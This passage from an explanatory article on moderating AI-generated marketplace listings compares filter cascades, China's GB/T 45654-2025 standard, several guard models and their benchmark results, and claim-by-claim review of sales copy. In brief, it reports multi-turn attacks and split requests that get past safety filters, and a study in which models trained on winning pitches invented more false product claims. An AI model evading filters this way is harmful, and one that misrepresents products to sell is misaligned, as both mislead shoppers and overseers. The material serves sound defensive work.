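| Narrow the task | Describe this tea, helps people with insomnia | A description without the health claim, and a note about what the tool left out |
| Send to a person | Describe these melatonin capsules, help you fall asleep faster | A wait while staff check the dose and the rules in each country of sale |

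Narrowing the task is often the most useful response to an honest merchant, who wanted a product description and may not know the claim is unlawful. The note explaining the omission matters because a merchant who thinks the tool forgot the insomnia claim will probably type it back in.

Some advertising tools leave users to narrow their own prompts. In 2024, Google told advertisers whose prompts had produced no images to reword them to avoid restricted content, such as faces and branded items. Search Engine Journal reported that people who asked for branded products would probably see an error message telling them to remove the brand terms. This advice helps someone who wants a picture of a running shoe, but telling a merchant who asked for ten invented reviews which words triggered the block would help them evade it. For severe violations, the tool can name the rule without identifying the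 words.

Human review works only when the user can wait. A merchant preparing a listing may accept an hour's delay, but a shopper in a chat won't, so a chat assistant needs a safe answer for doubtful questions.

### Why one message says little about intent

The instruction "Write a five-star review of this kettle, boils fast, lid sticks" could come from a shopper who owns the kettle or from the merchant who sells it. The example policy for reviews lets the shopper, but not the merchant, have help with the draft. A filter cannot distinguish these requests by their wording, however well it understands language, because they differ only in who is asking.

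Harmless requests can also sound harmful. Wang and colleagues tested a guard model called WildGuard on 1,000 such prompts. It wrongly flagged more than 10% when given only the prompt, but fewer than 5% when also given the reply. An operator can therefore let some doubtful requests through and rely on output review. This approach works better for health claims than for invented reviews, which are hard to recognise once written.

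**Conversation history** helps a filter catch requests that a user spreads over several messages. A merchant might ask for a description of the tea, then for a few lines about a woman who sleeps badly, and finally for those lines in the first person with a name and five stars. The result is recognizable as an invented testimonial only from the whole exchange. GuardChain checks each message alone, so it could miss this.

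A filter that has the dialogue history can still fail. Wang and colleagues tested an automated attack that adjusted its approach over several turns. Against one open model, it succeeded more than 90% of the time with most filters in place, including three that used the dialogue history. Someone asking for fake reviews is unlikely to put in that much effort, but the result suggests that giving a filter more text does not make it reliable.

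**Account data** can show whether the user is a merchant or a shopper, what they have bought and how often the filter has blocked them. Google uses account data to decide which advertisers may write image prompts. An account must have run ads for at least 30 days, have a history of following the rules and not advertise in a sensitive area such as sexual or political content. Newer accounts may still receive images that Google suggests automatically. The policy makes it harder to get around a ban by opening a new account, but it also restricts honest newcomers. A good record also doesn't prove that the next request is honest, particularly if someone has stolen the account.

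Checking the product category helps to interpret many instructions whose wording is ambiguous. "Helps you sleep" is a comfort claim for a mattress but may be a health claim for a capsule. An operator can also switch a tool off for whole categories. In November 2023, Meta barred the use of its new generative advertising tools for health, pharmaceuticals, financial services, housing and several other subjects while it worked on safeguards (Fortune, 2023). A category ban requires no judgement about the user's intent, but it also blocks a pharmacy that wants a plain picture of a toothbrush.

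### How much a cascade catches

Suppose the cheap stages pass 90% of forbidden requests on to the guard model and wrongly clear the other 10%. The guard model catches 95% of the forbidden requests it receives. Overall recall is then:

0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, or 85.5%

Out of 1,000 forbidden requests, 100 never reach the guard model, and it misses another 45. Even a perfect guard model would raise recall only to 90%. If the earlier stages passed on 99% of forbidden requests instead, the same guard model would bring recall to about 94%. In this example, the operator gains more by improving the earlier stages than by buying a better guard model.

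The alternative is to run both checks on every request and block it if either one flags it. To compare the two approaches, suppose that the first stage also flags 10% of permitted requests, that the guard model wrongly flags 2%, and that their errors are independent. The table shows the results for 10,000 requests, 100 of them forbidden.

| Arrangement | Recall | Permitted requests blocked | Precision | Requests the guard model reads |
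|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 85.5% | 20 | 81% | 1,080 |
| Guard model alone, on every request | 95% | 198 | 32% | 10,000 |
| Both on every request, block if either objects | 99.5% | 1,168 | 8% | 10,000 |

Running both checks on every request and blocking whatever either one flags catches 14 more forbidden requests than the cascade, but also blocks over 1,100 more legitimate ones. Few shops would accept that trade-off to stop an occasional health claim, which output review can still catch. If the operator blocks only requests that both checks flag, the results are the same as the cascade's, but the guard model processes almost 9,000 requests unnecessarily.

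The cascade's advantage in precision depends on the two stages making different mistakes. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on automated security testing, gives an example in which a second check raises precision from 14% to 57%. It warns that much of this gain can disappear if both stages use the same family of models with different prompts, because they tend to fail on the same inputs. In a cascade, the second stage would then also flag the harmless requests that the first wrongly flagged. If either check can block a request on its own, shared mistakes reduce recall instead, as they do with a filter and the model's own refusals. Pairing a simple classifier with a language model may reduce the overlap. In GuardChain's tests on familiar prompts, a word-counting classifier and the larger model shared only 23% of their errors.

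*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It checks both prompts and replies. The first stage only flags traffic for the second stage and never refuses anything, so the developers could set it to flag far more than they would want to block. It sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. The system cost 5.4 times less to run than Anthropic's earlier single classifier, though updating the second-stage model alone cut the cost threefold.

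Testers who tried to break the cascade found serious weaknesses at almost the same rate per attempt as with the single classifier, but took less time on average. The first stage accounted for about 77% of the running cost because it had to check everything, even though each check cost only about a third as much as one in the second stage.

### What China's standard requires

China has set numerical targets for some of these components in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). GB/T means the standard is recommended, but the authorities can use it when they register and test AI services. It is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and a tool for writing tea descriptions may not be one of them. Its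 drafters include Alibaba Cloud and Kuaishou, a video platform that also sells goods.

The standard requires providers to check what users type with keywords, classification models and other means. Providers must also announce that they will suspend service to anyone who repeatedly enters illegal or "unhealthy" content, but each provider decides how many attempts to allow. A service must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously seek illegal content and must answer all others, so a provider that refuses too much also fails to comply.

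An appendix marked as reference material lists 31 risks. Eight concern content such as subversion, terrorism, obscenity and harmful falsehoods, and nine concern discrimination. The other 14 include commercial violations, violations of other people's rights and unreliable answers in specialised services. A second reference appendix sets minimum sizes for the word list and the test banks.

| Component | Minimum size | Minimum coverage | Update |
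|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | 200 for each of the first eight risks, 100 for each kind of discrimination | Weekly |
| Questions to test generated content | 2,000 | All 31 risks, with 50 questions for each of the first 17 and 20 for each of the rest | Monthly |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 20 for each of the first 17 risks | Monthly |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 20 for each topic, such as China's political system, history, customs, gender and health | Monthly |

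The standard requires classification models to cover all 31 risks, but it sets no minimum accuracy for them and no minimum recall for the input filter. An assessor checks that the provider's technical documents describe a way to detect forbidden input and that the provider has published its suspension rule. A filter that missed half of all forbidden prompts could meet those requirements.

The commercial violations include unfair competition, which might cover fake reviews. But the keyword library and the must-refuse questions only have to cover the first 17 risks, which don't include commercial violations. False health claims might count as harmful falsehoods, though the standard doesn't mention such claims. The category minimums add up to only 2,500 of the 10,000 keywords, so a marketplace has room to add its own terms, but the standard doesn't require it to.

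The provider of a specialised model can leave irrelevant topics out of the questions the model must answer, but must then include them among the questions the model must refuse. For a shopping assistant, history could be one such topic.

CSET doubts that the stricter measures can be enforced, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. In its overview of China's generative AI standards, which covers translations up to December 2025, CSET also says it is unclear how far companies will follow them.

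### What a 95% pass mark proves

To test refusals, the assessor draws at least 300 questions at random from each of the two refusal banks. The model passes if it refuses at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

If a model correctly refuses 285 out of a sample of 300, the usual 95% confidence interval for its true refusal rate runs from roughly 92% to 97%. A model with a true rate of 93% would still pass about one time in ten, and one at exactly 95% would pass only slightly more often than it failed. The model would need about 293 correct refusals for the lower end of the interval to reach 95%.

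A model can also pass overall while failing completely on one type of risk. If a risk has only the minimum 20 questions in a bank of 500, about 12 of them will appear in a sample of 300. A model that answered all 12 and refused everything else would score 96% and pass.

The refusal test score applies only to questions like those in the bank, so it doesn't show how the model would respond to the same requests in different words. The standard also suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. If those questions reappear in the refusal test, a high score may show only that the model has learned them.

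A marketplace could use the same method with its own test requests for fake reviews and unlawful health claims, but it would need many more than 20 per category. With only 20, a filter that blocked 19 requests for fake reviews would again score 95%, but its true blocking rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 99%.

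## Guard models and the risk labels they assign

A guard model is usually an ordinary language model retrained to judge text instead of replying to it. Its risk label can include a category such as fraud, a severity such as "unsafe", and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

Alibaba, which owns Taobao, has released two guard models that anyone can download, Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard. The generative version of Qwen3Guard grades the severity of a risk. YuFeng-XGuard assigns a risk category with a confidence score, and its larger version accepts new rules without retraining. Neither model has a default category for deceptive advertising, so a shop that wants to catch fake reviews has to supply its own rules or training examples.

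### How a language model gives a verdict

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. To classify a merchant's request, the software builds a prompt with an instruction, the policy or a list of categories, the request and the required answer format. Training has made a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe" the most likely continuation of this prompt.

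Software can extract a guard model's verdict by matching patterns in the text the model writes. In *Safety Context Injection* (2026), for example, a parser turns "Safety: Unsafe; Category: Violence" into a label and a list of categories. This method is simple but doesn't produce a score.

For a score, the software needs the numbers behind the model's choice. The model gives every possible next token a raw value, called a logit. If u is the logit for "unsafe" and s is the logit for "safe", then:

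Confidence that the text is unsafe = e^u ÷ (e^u + e^s)

With u = 2.0 and s = 0.5, the confidence is 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 1.65), or about 0.82. Many evaluations don't use this confidence score. *RePolicy* (2026), which compares several guards, uses logits only for Google's ShieldGemma and the written verdict for the others.

A request with a confidence of 0.82 has an 82% chance of being forbidden only if the model is well calibrated, that is, if about 82% of the requests with this score really are forbidden. A model that is well calibrated on questions about weapons may not be well calibrated on questions about tea. An operator can check the calibration by having staff label a sample of its own requests.

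Developers train the model on examples with known verdicts. For each example, they compute a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, and adjust the model to reduce it. A probability of 0.9 for the correct verdict gives a loss of about 0.11, while 0.1 gives 2.30, so confident mistakes have the most influence. If the answer also includes an explanation, the verdict is only a small part of the text. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) compensated for this in the first stage of training their guard by giving verdict tokens four times the weight of other tokens.

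### Generative Qwen3Guard and its "controversial" label

Generative Qwen3Guard comes in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters and supports 119 languages and dialects. It labels a prompt or reply as safe, controversial or unsafe and names a category of harm. For replies, it also reports whether the chatbot refused. A companion model, Stream Qwen3Guard, checks a reply token by token as the chatbot generates it.

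The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a training set of more than 1.19 million samples, 41% of them prompts and 59% replies. Almost half were in Chinese or English. People labelled some of the data, and language models generated much of the rest from lists of keywords for each category. The team also paired harmful prompts with harmless ones of the same form, such as requests for instructions on making a bomb and on making a cake. Without such pairs, the model might learn to treat the phrase "how to make" as suspicious. A shop could similarly pair a request to write ten reviews from different customers with a request to write ten questions that different customers are likely to ask.

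Chatbots with safety training rarely write harmful replies, so the team used base models, which lack that training, to generate them. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels, using a small set of human labels as a reference. Their combined labels had an F1 score above 90% on examples that people checked, though some errors remained.

The "controversial" label is for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on the application's policy. The team had few examples of it, so it used disagreement between models to find more:

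1. It split the training data into two halves.
2. On the first half, it trained two models, one with a larger share of safe examples and the other with a larger share of unsafe ones. The different balance made one model stricter than the other.
3. Both models labelled the second half. Where their verdicts conflicted, the item became "controversial".
4. The team swapped the halves and repeated the process.

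It then used a larger model to clean up the labels, which raised F1 scores by about 0.5 to 1 point on average.

This procedure finds items near the boundary between safe and unsafe, but it doesn't measure whether people disagree about them. Two models might also label a sentence differently because it is badly written or unlike anything in their training data. For a shop, the label is perhaps most useful as a reason to review the item again, taking into account the product category and the merchant's history.

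### Why the same model scores 69% and 83%

An operator can run Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats it as safe. The choice has a large effect on its F1 scores. These are the 8-billion-parameter model's results on four sets of English prompts, with averages over all seven sets that the team used:

| Test set | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
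| ToxicChat | 68.9% | 82.8% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| Aegis | 91.4% | 76.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1% | 82.5% |
| Average of all seven | 86.2% | 86.3% |

Both columns use the same model outputs and differ only in how they treat the middle label. ToxicChat, a collection of real questions to a chatbot, has permissive labels, so strict mode flags many prompts that are labelled harmless. Aegis has stricter labels, so loose mode misses prompts that are labelled harmful. A low score on either dataset can therefore mean that the guard's policy differs from the labellers' policy.

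The Qwen Team reports an average of 90.0% for this model, counting the better mode's score on each test set. In either mode alone, the average is about 86%, slightly below the 87.0% of PolyGuard, a rival model of similar size. The higher figure still has some value because an operator would also choose the mode that suits its policy, but the operator would first need its own labelled examples to find out which mode that is.

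Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) report similar evidence in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*. They trained the same guard design separately on three datasets. The version trained on ToxicChat had an F1 score of 83.7% on ToxicChat's test prompts, while the other two scored about 70%. Part of that gap could come from differences in topic and style instead of policy.

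The choice of mode matters less for replies than for prompts. On the English tests of the 8-billion-parameter model, the two modes differ by at most 6.3 points for replies and 15.4 for prompts. The Qwen Team suggests that the makers of some test sets let doubtful prompts through and trust the chatbot to answer safely, while others prefer to block them.

### YuFeng-XGuard's first token and its explanation

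YuFeng-XGuard has more detailed categories for harmful content, with 28 in nine groups. Each has a short code, such as "med" for medicine or "fin" for finance, and "sec" means safe. In *YuFeng-XGuard*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) took the categories from an earlier safety benchmark and trained the model on about 2.8 million examples.

The first token the model generates is one of these codes, and the probability of that token is the confidence score. The software can stop there, which makes the check fast. If staff want a reason, the model can then write an explanation. The operator sets a separate threshold for each category, and the system labels a text unsafe only if the score for the chosen category reaches that category's threshold. Lin and colleagues used thresholds of 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for replies in their tests.

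The verdict comes first, so the explanation can't have influenced it. The explanations can also contain mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, the operator has banned descriptions of body parts that use more than three adjectives in a suggestive context. The model flags a sentence about a woman touching her collarbone. Its explanation gives the number of adjectives describing the collarbone as four, but lists five, three of which describe her fingers. The verdict may still be right, but a merchant who received this explanation in an appeal could reasonably object to it.

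Writing the explanation before the verdict does not automatically improve the verdict. When Lin and colleagues tried this with a model trained on two million examples, its F1 score on multilingual prompts fell from 76.3% to 74.2%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts then raised the score to 79.3%. They left that step out of the released model because it barely improved the faster mode, which gives the verdict first. Islam and colleagues also caution that a written chain of reasoning does not necessarily reflect how a model reached its decision.

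### Changing the rules at run time

The prompt for the 8-billion-parameter YuFeng-XGuard has a space for extra rules, which the paper calls a dynamic policy. An operator can use it to add a category, or to widen or narrow an existing one. For instance, the operator could narrow "medicine" to text that encourages people to buy prescription drugs through unofficial channels. The change applies as soon as the software sends the new prompt.

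The developers taught the guard model to use such rules by having a larger model write new rules for existing examples. Some of these rules reversed the correct answer, for example by banning a text that the default policy allowed, so the guard model could not succeed by judging the text alone. The larger model then wrote a new verdict using only the text and the rule, and a separate checking model helped remove inconsistent examples. The smaller YuFeng-XGuard, with 0.6 billion parameters, did not receive this training.

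Lin and colleagues tested the result in two ways. One test simulated an online shop that adds new rules, such as a ban on goods that infringe intellectual property, and the other changed the scope of existing categories. The table includes gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI guard model that works from a written policy, and general-purpose Qwen3 models.

| Model | New shop rules: recall | Precision | F1 | Changed categories: recall | Precision | F1 |
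|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard, 8 billion | 84% | 99% | 91% | 89% | 65% | 75% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion | 64% | 99% | 77% | 95% | 52% | 67% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion, no reasoning | 32% | 99% | 49% | 4% | 50% | 7% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion, with reasoning | 86% | 100% | 92% | 96% | 56% | 71% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion, with reasoning | 91% | 99% | 95% | 96% | 64% | 77% |

With new shop rules, YuFeng-XGuard missed about one violation in six but raised almost no false alarms. It did nearly as well as the Qwen3 model of the same size with reasoning, which is slower because it generates a chain of thought before answering. When the rules changed the scope of an existing category, about a third of YuFeng-XGuard's flags were wrong, and the other models had the same weakness. This is probably because models still partly apply the definition they learned in training. A shop might therefore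 get better results by adding a category for unlawful health claims than by widening "medicine", though the two tests used different examples, so their results are only roughly comparable.

The paper also shows the model applying a new category for restricted goods, which includes wildlife and hunting tools. A merchant asks for three selling points for a mousetrap, with emphasis on its ability to catch weasels. The model assigns the request to the new category with a confidence of 0.67. Its explanation mentions wildlife protection laws, which the policy does not mention. A human reviewer might also be unsure whether a mousetrap that can catch weasels counts as a hunting tool.

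### Where fake reviews fit in the default categories

Qwen3Guard's categories are violence, non-violent illegal acts, sexual content, personal information, suicide and self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics, copyright violation and, for prompts only, jailbreaks. A request for fake reviews might fall under unethical acts or non-violent illegal acts. In YuFeng-XGuard, it could fall under economic crimes, which mainly covers offences such as money laundering and financial fraud, or under social ethics, which includes cheating. The claim that a tea "helps people with insomnia" is close to YuFeng-XGuard's "medicine" category, but that category is described as covering diagnoses, treatment plans and prescriptions from unqualified people.

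Either guard might flag some fake reviews under these headings, but staff would learn little from the label about what was wrong. The guard would probably also miss requests that sound like routine marketing.

Guards can perform very differently on subjects that only some of them were trained on. On the Qwen Team's own Chinese test of politically sensitive prompts, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had an F1 score of 88.6% in strict mode. PolyGuard scored 48.3%, and none of the other guards compared reached 20%. The team built the test around Qwen3Guard's own policy, which favours it in this comparison, but Qwen3Guard would be at a similar disadvantage if it were tested on a shop's advertising rules.

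Custom rules are easier to add to some guard models than to others. *OwlSight* (2026) supplied its own criterion to ShieldGemma as a guideline and to Meta's Llama Guard 4 as a custom category, but tested Qwen3Guard with its fixed categories. A shop would probably have to retrain Qwen3Guard to add a category for fake reviews.

### An added category for fake reviews

YuFeng-XGuard's format for a new category is a single letter, a name and one or more definitions. The code has to be a single letter so that it fits in one token. The example policy for fake and purchased reviews could become two categories:

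- **a: Invented Reviews**
  - Any request for a review, rating or testimonial in a customer's voice, unless the request includes a real customer's own words.
  - Requests to translate a genuine review or reply to one are safe.
- **b: Rewards for Favourable Reviews**
  - Any request for an offer that rewards people for reviews only if the reviews are favourable, or only if they are unfavourable. The condition may be stated or implied.
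  - Requests to invite every buyer to leave an honest review are safe, with or without a reward.

YuFeng-XGuard doesn't return a severity, so the example policy gives invented reviews and conditional discounts separate letters. It treats invented reviews as severe and conditional discounts as moderate, and the operator's software can look up the severity from the letter.

These definitions are for merchants. The software would send different rules for a shopper's account, so a merchant can't change the rules by claiming to be a shopper.

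Suppose a merchant types "Write 20 five-star reviews of my kettle from different customers". The software finds that the account belongs to a merchant, inserts the two categories into the prompt and adds the request at the end. The model calculates a probability for every category code, and "a" has the highest. This score is above the threshold, which is 0.5 for both categories in this example, so the software applies the example policy's response to severe violations. The scores below are invented.

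| Request | a | b | Safe | Other | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write 20 five-star reviews of my kettle from different customers | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | Label a |
| Offer 10% off for a five-star review | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.02 | Label b |
| Ask everyone who bought the kettle to leave a review | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.01 | Safe |
| Write five glowing reviews and offer 10% off to buyers who post one | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.02 | Passes |

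The last request passes even though it breaks both rules. The model assigns the forbidden categories a combined probability of 0.92, but no single category reaches 0.5. The operator could fix this by adding up the scores of all the forbidden categories.

A combined threshold would sometimes cause false alarms. In another example from Lin and colleagues, the operator has narrowed the terrorism category to open praise of terrorist leaders. The text contains no such praise, and the model correctly labels it safe, but with a confidence of only 0.45. If the codes' probabilities add up to 1, the forbidden categories total 0.55, so a combined threshold of 0.5 would have flagged the text.

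### Writing a full policy for a guard

For gpt-oss-safeguard, the operator writes a complete policy instead of adding to a default list. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), prepared with the non-profit ROOST, recommends including instructions, definitions, criteria for forbidden and permitted content, and four to six short examples near the boundary between the two. The policy should avoid vague words such as "generally" and state which rule takes priority if two conflict. Early tests suggested that policies of 400 to 600 tokens, or a few hundred English words, work best. The pairs of similar requests in the example policy for reviews would work well in the examples section.

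The guide's sample policy on spam gives each text two labels, one for what it contains and one for what it requests. For example, "Write a sales blast message with 10 links" requests spam but isn't spam itself. A policy on reviews could make the same distinction. The input filter would need the request label for a prompt asking for ten reviews, since the prompt contains no review, while output review would need the content label for finished text that requests nothing, such as a paragraph praising a kettle. OpenAI lists screening for reviews that appear likely to be fake as one possible use of the model.

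One of the guide's output formats includes a confidence field with a value such as "high". This value is a word the model generates, not the probability of a verdict token. An operator can't set a precise threshold on it and would need to test how often verdicts marked "high" are correct.

Ready-made policies exist for some subjects. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced a set of policies for protecting teenagers, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard. A marketplace would still need its own policy on reviews and product claims.

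### Whether guards follow the policy they receive

A guard model that accepts new rules can still apply them badly. OpenAI gave gpt-oss-safeguard several policies at once and counted a text as correct only if the model gave the right answer under every policy. The 120-billion-parameter version succeeded on 46.3% of texts, and GPT-5 with reasoning, a much larger general model, on 43.2%, according to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. A large marketplace with years of decisions by its own staff could therefore do better by training a classifier for its most common violations and using a written policy for new ones.

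In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested guard models on 1,000 conversations and 3,000 written policies. Most of the researchers work at ByteDance, which owns Douyin. The simplest policies had about 16 independent rules. The next level added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest restated everything in invented terminology so that models could not rely on prior knowledge. An answer counted as correct only if it listed exactly the rules that the conversation broke.

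OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did this for 54.0% of cases with the simplest policies, 35.3% with exceptions and 12.9% with the invented terminology. This is a harsh test because the average conversation broke more than five rules. With the simplest policies, GPT-5.5 missed or wrongly added only about 10% of all the rules that it or the answer key listed. A two-rule policy on reviews should be much easier.

The way Zhang and colleagues presented the policy mattered more for gpt-oss-safeguard. With exceptions and the full policy in one prompt, the larger version found the exact set of broken rules in 2.0% of cases. When the researchers gave it one rule at a time, along with the parts of the policy that affected that rule, it succeeded in 42.3%. This method takes more compute because the model has to run once for every rule.

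Even GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a claim that the chatbot had quoted or denied as if the chatbot had endorsed it, so a product label stating that a tea is not a treatment for insomnia could cause a false alarm. Models also applied exceptions too readily, often because one phrase resembled the exception's condition. An operator should therefore test the exception for a real customer's own words in category "a".

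*LPG* (2026) describes an experiment that a shop could easily copy. The researchers took texts that broke a rule, deleted that rule from the policy and ran the guard again, so the correct answer was now "safe". DynaGuard, an 8-billion-parameter guard built for user-written rules, changed its verdict in only 36% of cases. A general Qwen3 model half its size did so in 64%, or 82% with reasoning. DynaGuard seems to have flagged many of the texts because they looked harmful in general. Just reordering the rules lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

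### Newer guards that score each rule

Some guard models released in autumn 2026 can score several rules separately in one run. A request that breaks two rules can then score 0.9 on both, whereas YuFeng-XGuard's category scores must add up to 1. PolicyLM, a small model from Musubi with 1.7 billion parameters, returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of several categories and is fast enough for live chat, according to Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*.

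CoPE-B-S1, which the company Zentropi released on October 22, works in a similar way. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) says the cost stays roughly constant as the operator adds questions, apart from the cost of the longer prompt. On the company's own benchmark of how closely models follow an operator's criteria, the model scored 0.766, against 0.777 for OpenAI's general model GPT-5.4 and 0.045 for Llama Guard 4. Zentropi's *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026) lists a price of $0.01 per million tokens after a free allowance, compared with $2.50 for GPT-5.4. A marketplace that checked 30,000 listings a day at 1,000 tokens each would pay about $0.30 a day for CoPE-B-S1 and $75 for GPT-5.4.

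Feng and colleagues provide an outside comparison of several guards, in which the models received policies with each example. Their own test set, AdaptiveSafety, is mainly records of AI agents using software tools. The second set, DynaBench, has rules closer to a company's customer service instructions, such as a ban on emojis. Half or nearly half of the examples in each set break a rule, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%.

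| Model | Accuracy on AdaptiveSafety | Recall | Accuracy on DynaBench | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 58.9% | 26.2% | 51.9% | 2.2% |
| YuFeng-XGuard, 8 billion | 57.3% | 29.0% | 50.1% | 22.1% |
| DynaGuard, 8 billion | 64.1% | 73.0% | 80.1% | 68.9% |
| Jev | 82.4% | 88.2% | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 93.8% | 83.1% | 74.9% |
| AdaGuard, 8 billion | 89.5% | 82.2% | 76.8% | 74.9% |

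YuFeng-XGuard did far worse here than on Alibaba's test of new shop rules. The researchers gave it a single catch-all category for breaking any of the supplied rules, which doesn't fit its usual format well. It also produced 139 invalid answers out of 1,000 on AdaptiveSafety, and each counted as an error. The results suggest that an operator should give the model a few specific categories rather than a long rulebook.

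AdaGuard's results are more encouraging for shops that have some of their own data. Feng and colleagues built it by retraining Qwen3Guard on 10,939 examples, many of which showed the same behaviour under different policies. Recall on DynaBench rose from 2% to 75%. The gain on AdaptiveSafety was also large, but its test examples came from the same process as the training data.

Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, had the highest accuracy on DynaBench. It returns a probability for each rule, and the researchers counted a rule as broken if the probability was at least 0.5. *Jev-Guard* (2026) adds a step before the verdict that selects the relevant policy from a tree covering subjects such as privacy and legal compliance. This step chose the right branch in 93.1% of cases. Selection and verdict together took an average of 240 milliseconds, compared with 58 milliseconds for the verdict alone.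 A marketplace could often avoid the extra delay and the selection errors by using ordinary software to choose the policy based on the account type, product category and country of sale, which it already knows.

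## Reviewing generated sales copy for false and unlawful claims

The prompt "chamomile tea, twenty bags, relaxing" is lawful, so an input filter should let it through. The generated copy may still describe the tea as certified organic or claim that it improves sleep. A guard model with the right policy can recognise the sleep claim as a forbidden type, but it can't determine whether the tea is organic, because that depends on the product. Finished copy therefore needs two checks, one against the filter policy and one against the product record.

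### Why a harmless prompt can produce unlawful copy

A model can add false or unlawful claims because they are common in text about similar products. Training it to sell can make this worse. Retailers already test which advertisements get more clicks, and a company could go further by training its model on the versions that sold best. If an invented detail makes a product more attractive, the versions that contain it will tend to sell better, and the model will learn to imitate them without anyone asking for a false claim.

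In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from 1,024 Amazon descriptions of electronics, with instructions to stay truthful. For each product, 20 simulated customers compared two pitches, commented on both and chose one. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played the customers, each with a different biography. El and Zou then retrained the models on the pitches that most customers preferred. In a second version of the training, the models also learned to predict the customers' comments.

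The trained models then wrote pitches for another 1,024 products. A larger model, GPT-4o, compared each pitch with the product description and flagged misrepresentations. The sales gain in the table is the trained model's share of customer choices minus 50% when it competed with the untrained model.

| Model | Training | Sales gain, in percentage points | Pitches with misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
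| Qwen | None | – | 0.91% |
| Qwen | Winning pitches | 0.08 | 1.43% |
| Qwen | Winning pitches and comments | 0.52 | 1.27% |
| Llama | None | – | 2.28% |
| Llama | Winning pitches | 6.26 | 2.41% |
| Llama | Winning pitches and comments | 5.93 | 2.60% |

In one example, the untrained model described a case for a Garmin watch without naming the material. After training on comments, it described the case as "soft and flexible silicone", although the product description never mentioned silicone.

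The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different ways of training Llama. The 14% rise amounts to about three extra pitches out of 1,024, which is less than the variation between GPT-4o's checks. In three runs of the check on the untrained Llama model, GPT-4o flagged between 1.76% and 2.54% of pitches. Qwen's misrepresentations rose by as much as 57%, but its sales hardly improved, so its results don't show that deception sold more.

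The finding that training increases misrepresentation is more convincing than the size of the increase. El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers defined by age, income and other demographics, and misrepresentation rose again for both models under both kinds of training. They also checked GPT-4o's verdicts on 20 sales pitches by hand and agreed with 18. When real people compared descriptions from the untrained Llama model and the version trained on comments, they preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. The training evidently made the copy more persuasive, though the false details may not have been the reason.

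Even small percentages matter for a large marketplace. If Qwen's rates applied to the roughly 30,000 AI-written listings Amazon averaged each day in 2025, training on winning pitches would raise the daily number with a misrepresentation from about 270 to about 430.

### Checking the copy claim by claim

A reviewer, human or automated, can check a finished draft in four steps:

1. Split the copy into separate claims. "Twenty bags of organic chamomile" contains a quantity, a certification and an ingredient.
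2. Compare each claim with the product record, which may support it, contradict it or contain nothing about it.
3. Test each claim against the filter policy for the product's category and country of sale.
4. Pass the claim, rewrite the copy without it, block it, or refer it to a person.

Suppose the tool returns this draft: "Twenty bags of certified organic chamomile tea. Helps people with insomnia." The product record lists 20 bags, chamomile flowers as the only ingredient, and no certificates.

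| Claim | Product record | Filter policy | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty bags | Supports it | Permits it | Pass |
| Certified organic | Contains no certificate | Permits it with a certificate | Rewrite without it, and refer to staff if the merchant sends a certificate |
| Helps people with insomnia | Contains nothing about it | Forbids it for a food | Block the claim and explain the rule |

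The merchant would then receive "Twenty bags of chamomile tea", with a note about the two omissions. If the merchant typed the insomnia claim back in and tried to publish the listing, the same review could block it.

A rewrite can make much the same promise in different words. For example, a model that has to replace "helps people with insomnia" might write "for deep, restful nights". The operator can review the new version too, or use ordinary software to delete the offending sentence instead.

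Splitting copy into claims can also change its meaning. If the software reduces "this tea is not a treatment for insomnia" to "treatment for insomnia", the reviewer will flag a truthful warning. Keeping the original sentence beside each extracted claim helps avoid this. Words such as "delicious" express an opinion and have no matching field in the record, so the reviewer can leave them alone unless they imply something factual, as "calming" might for a capsule.

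### Automated review of advertisements at Amazon

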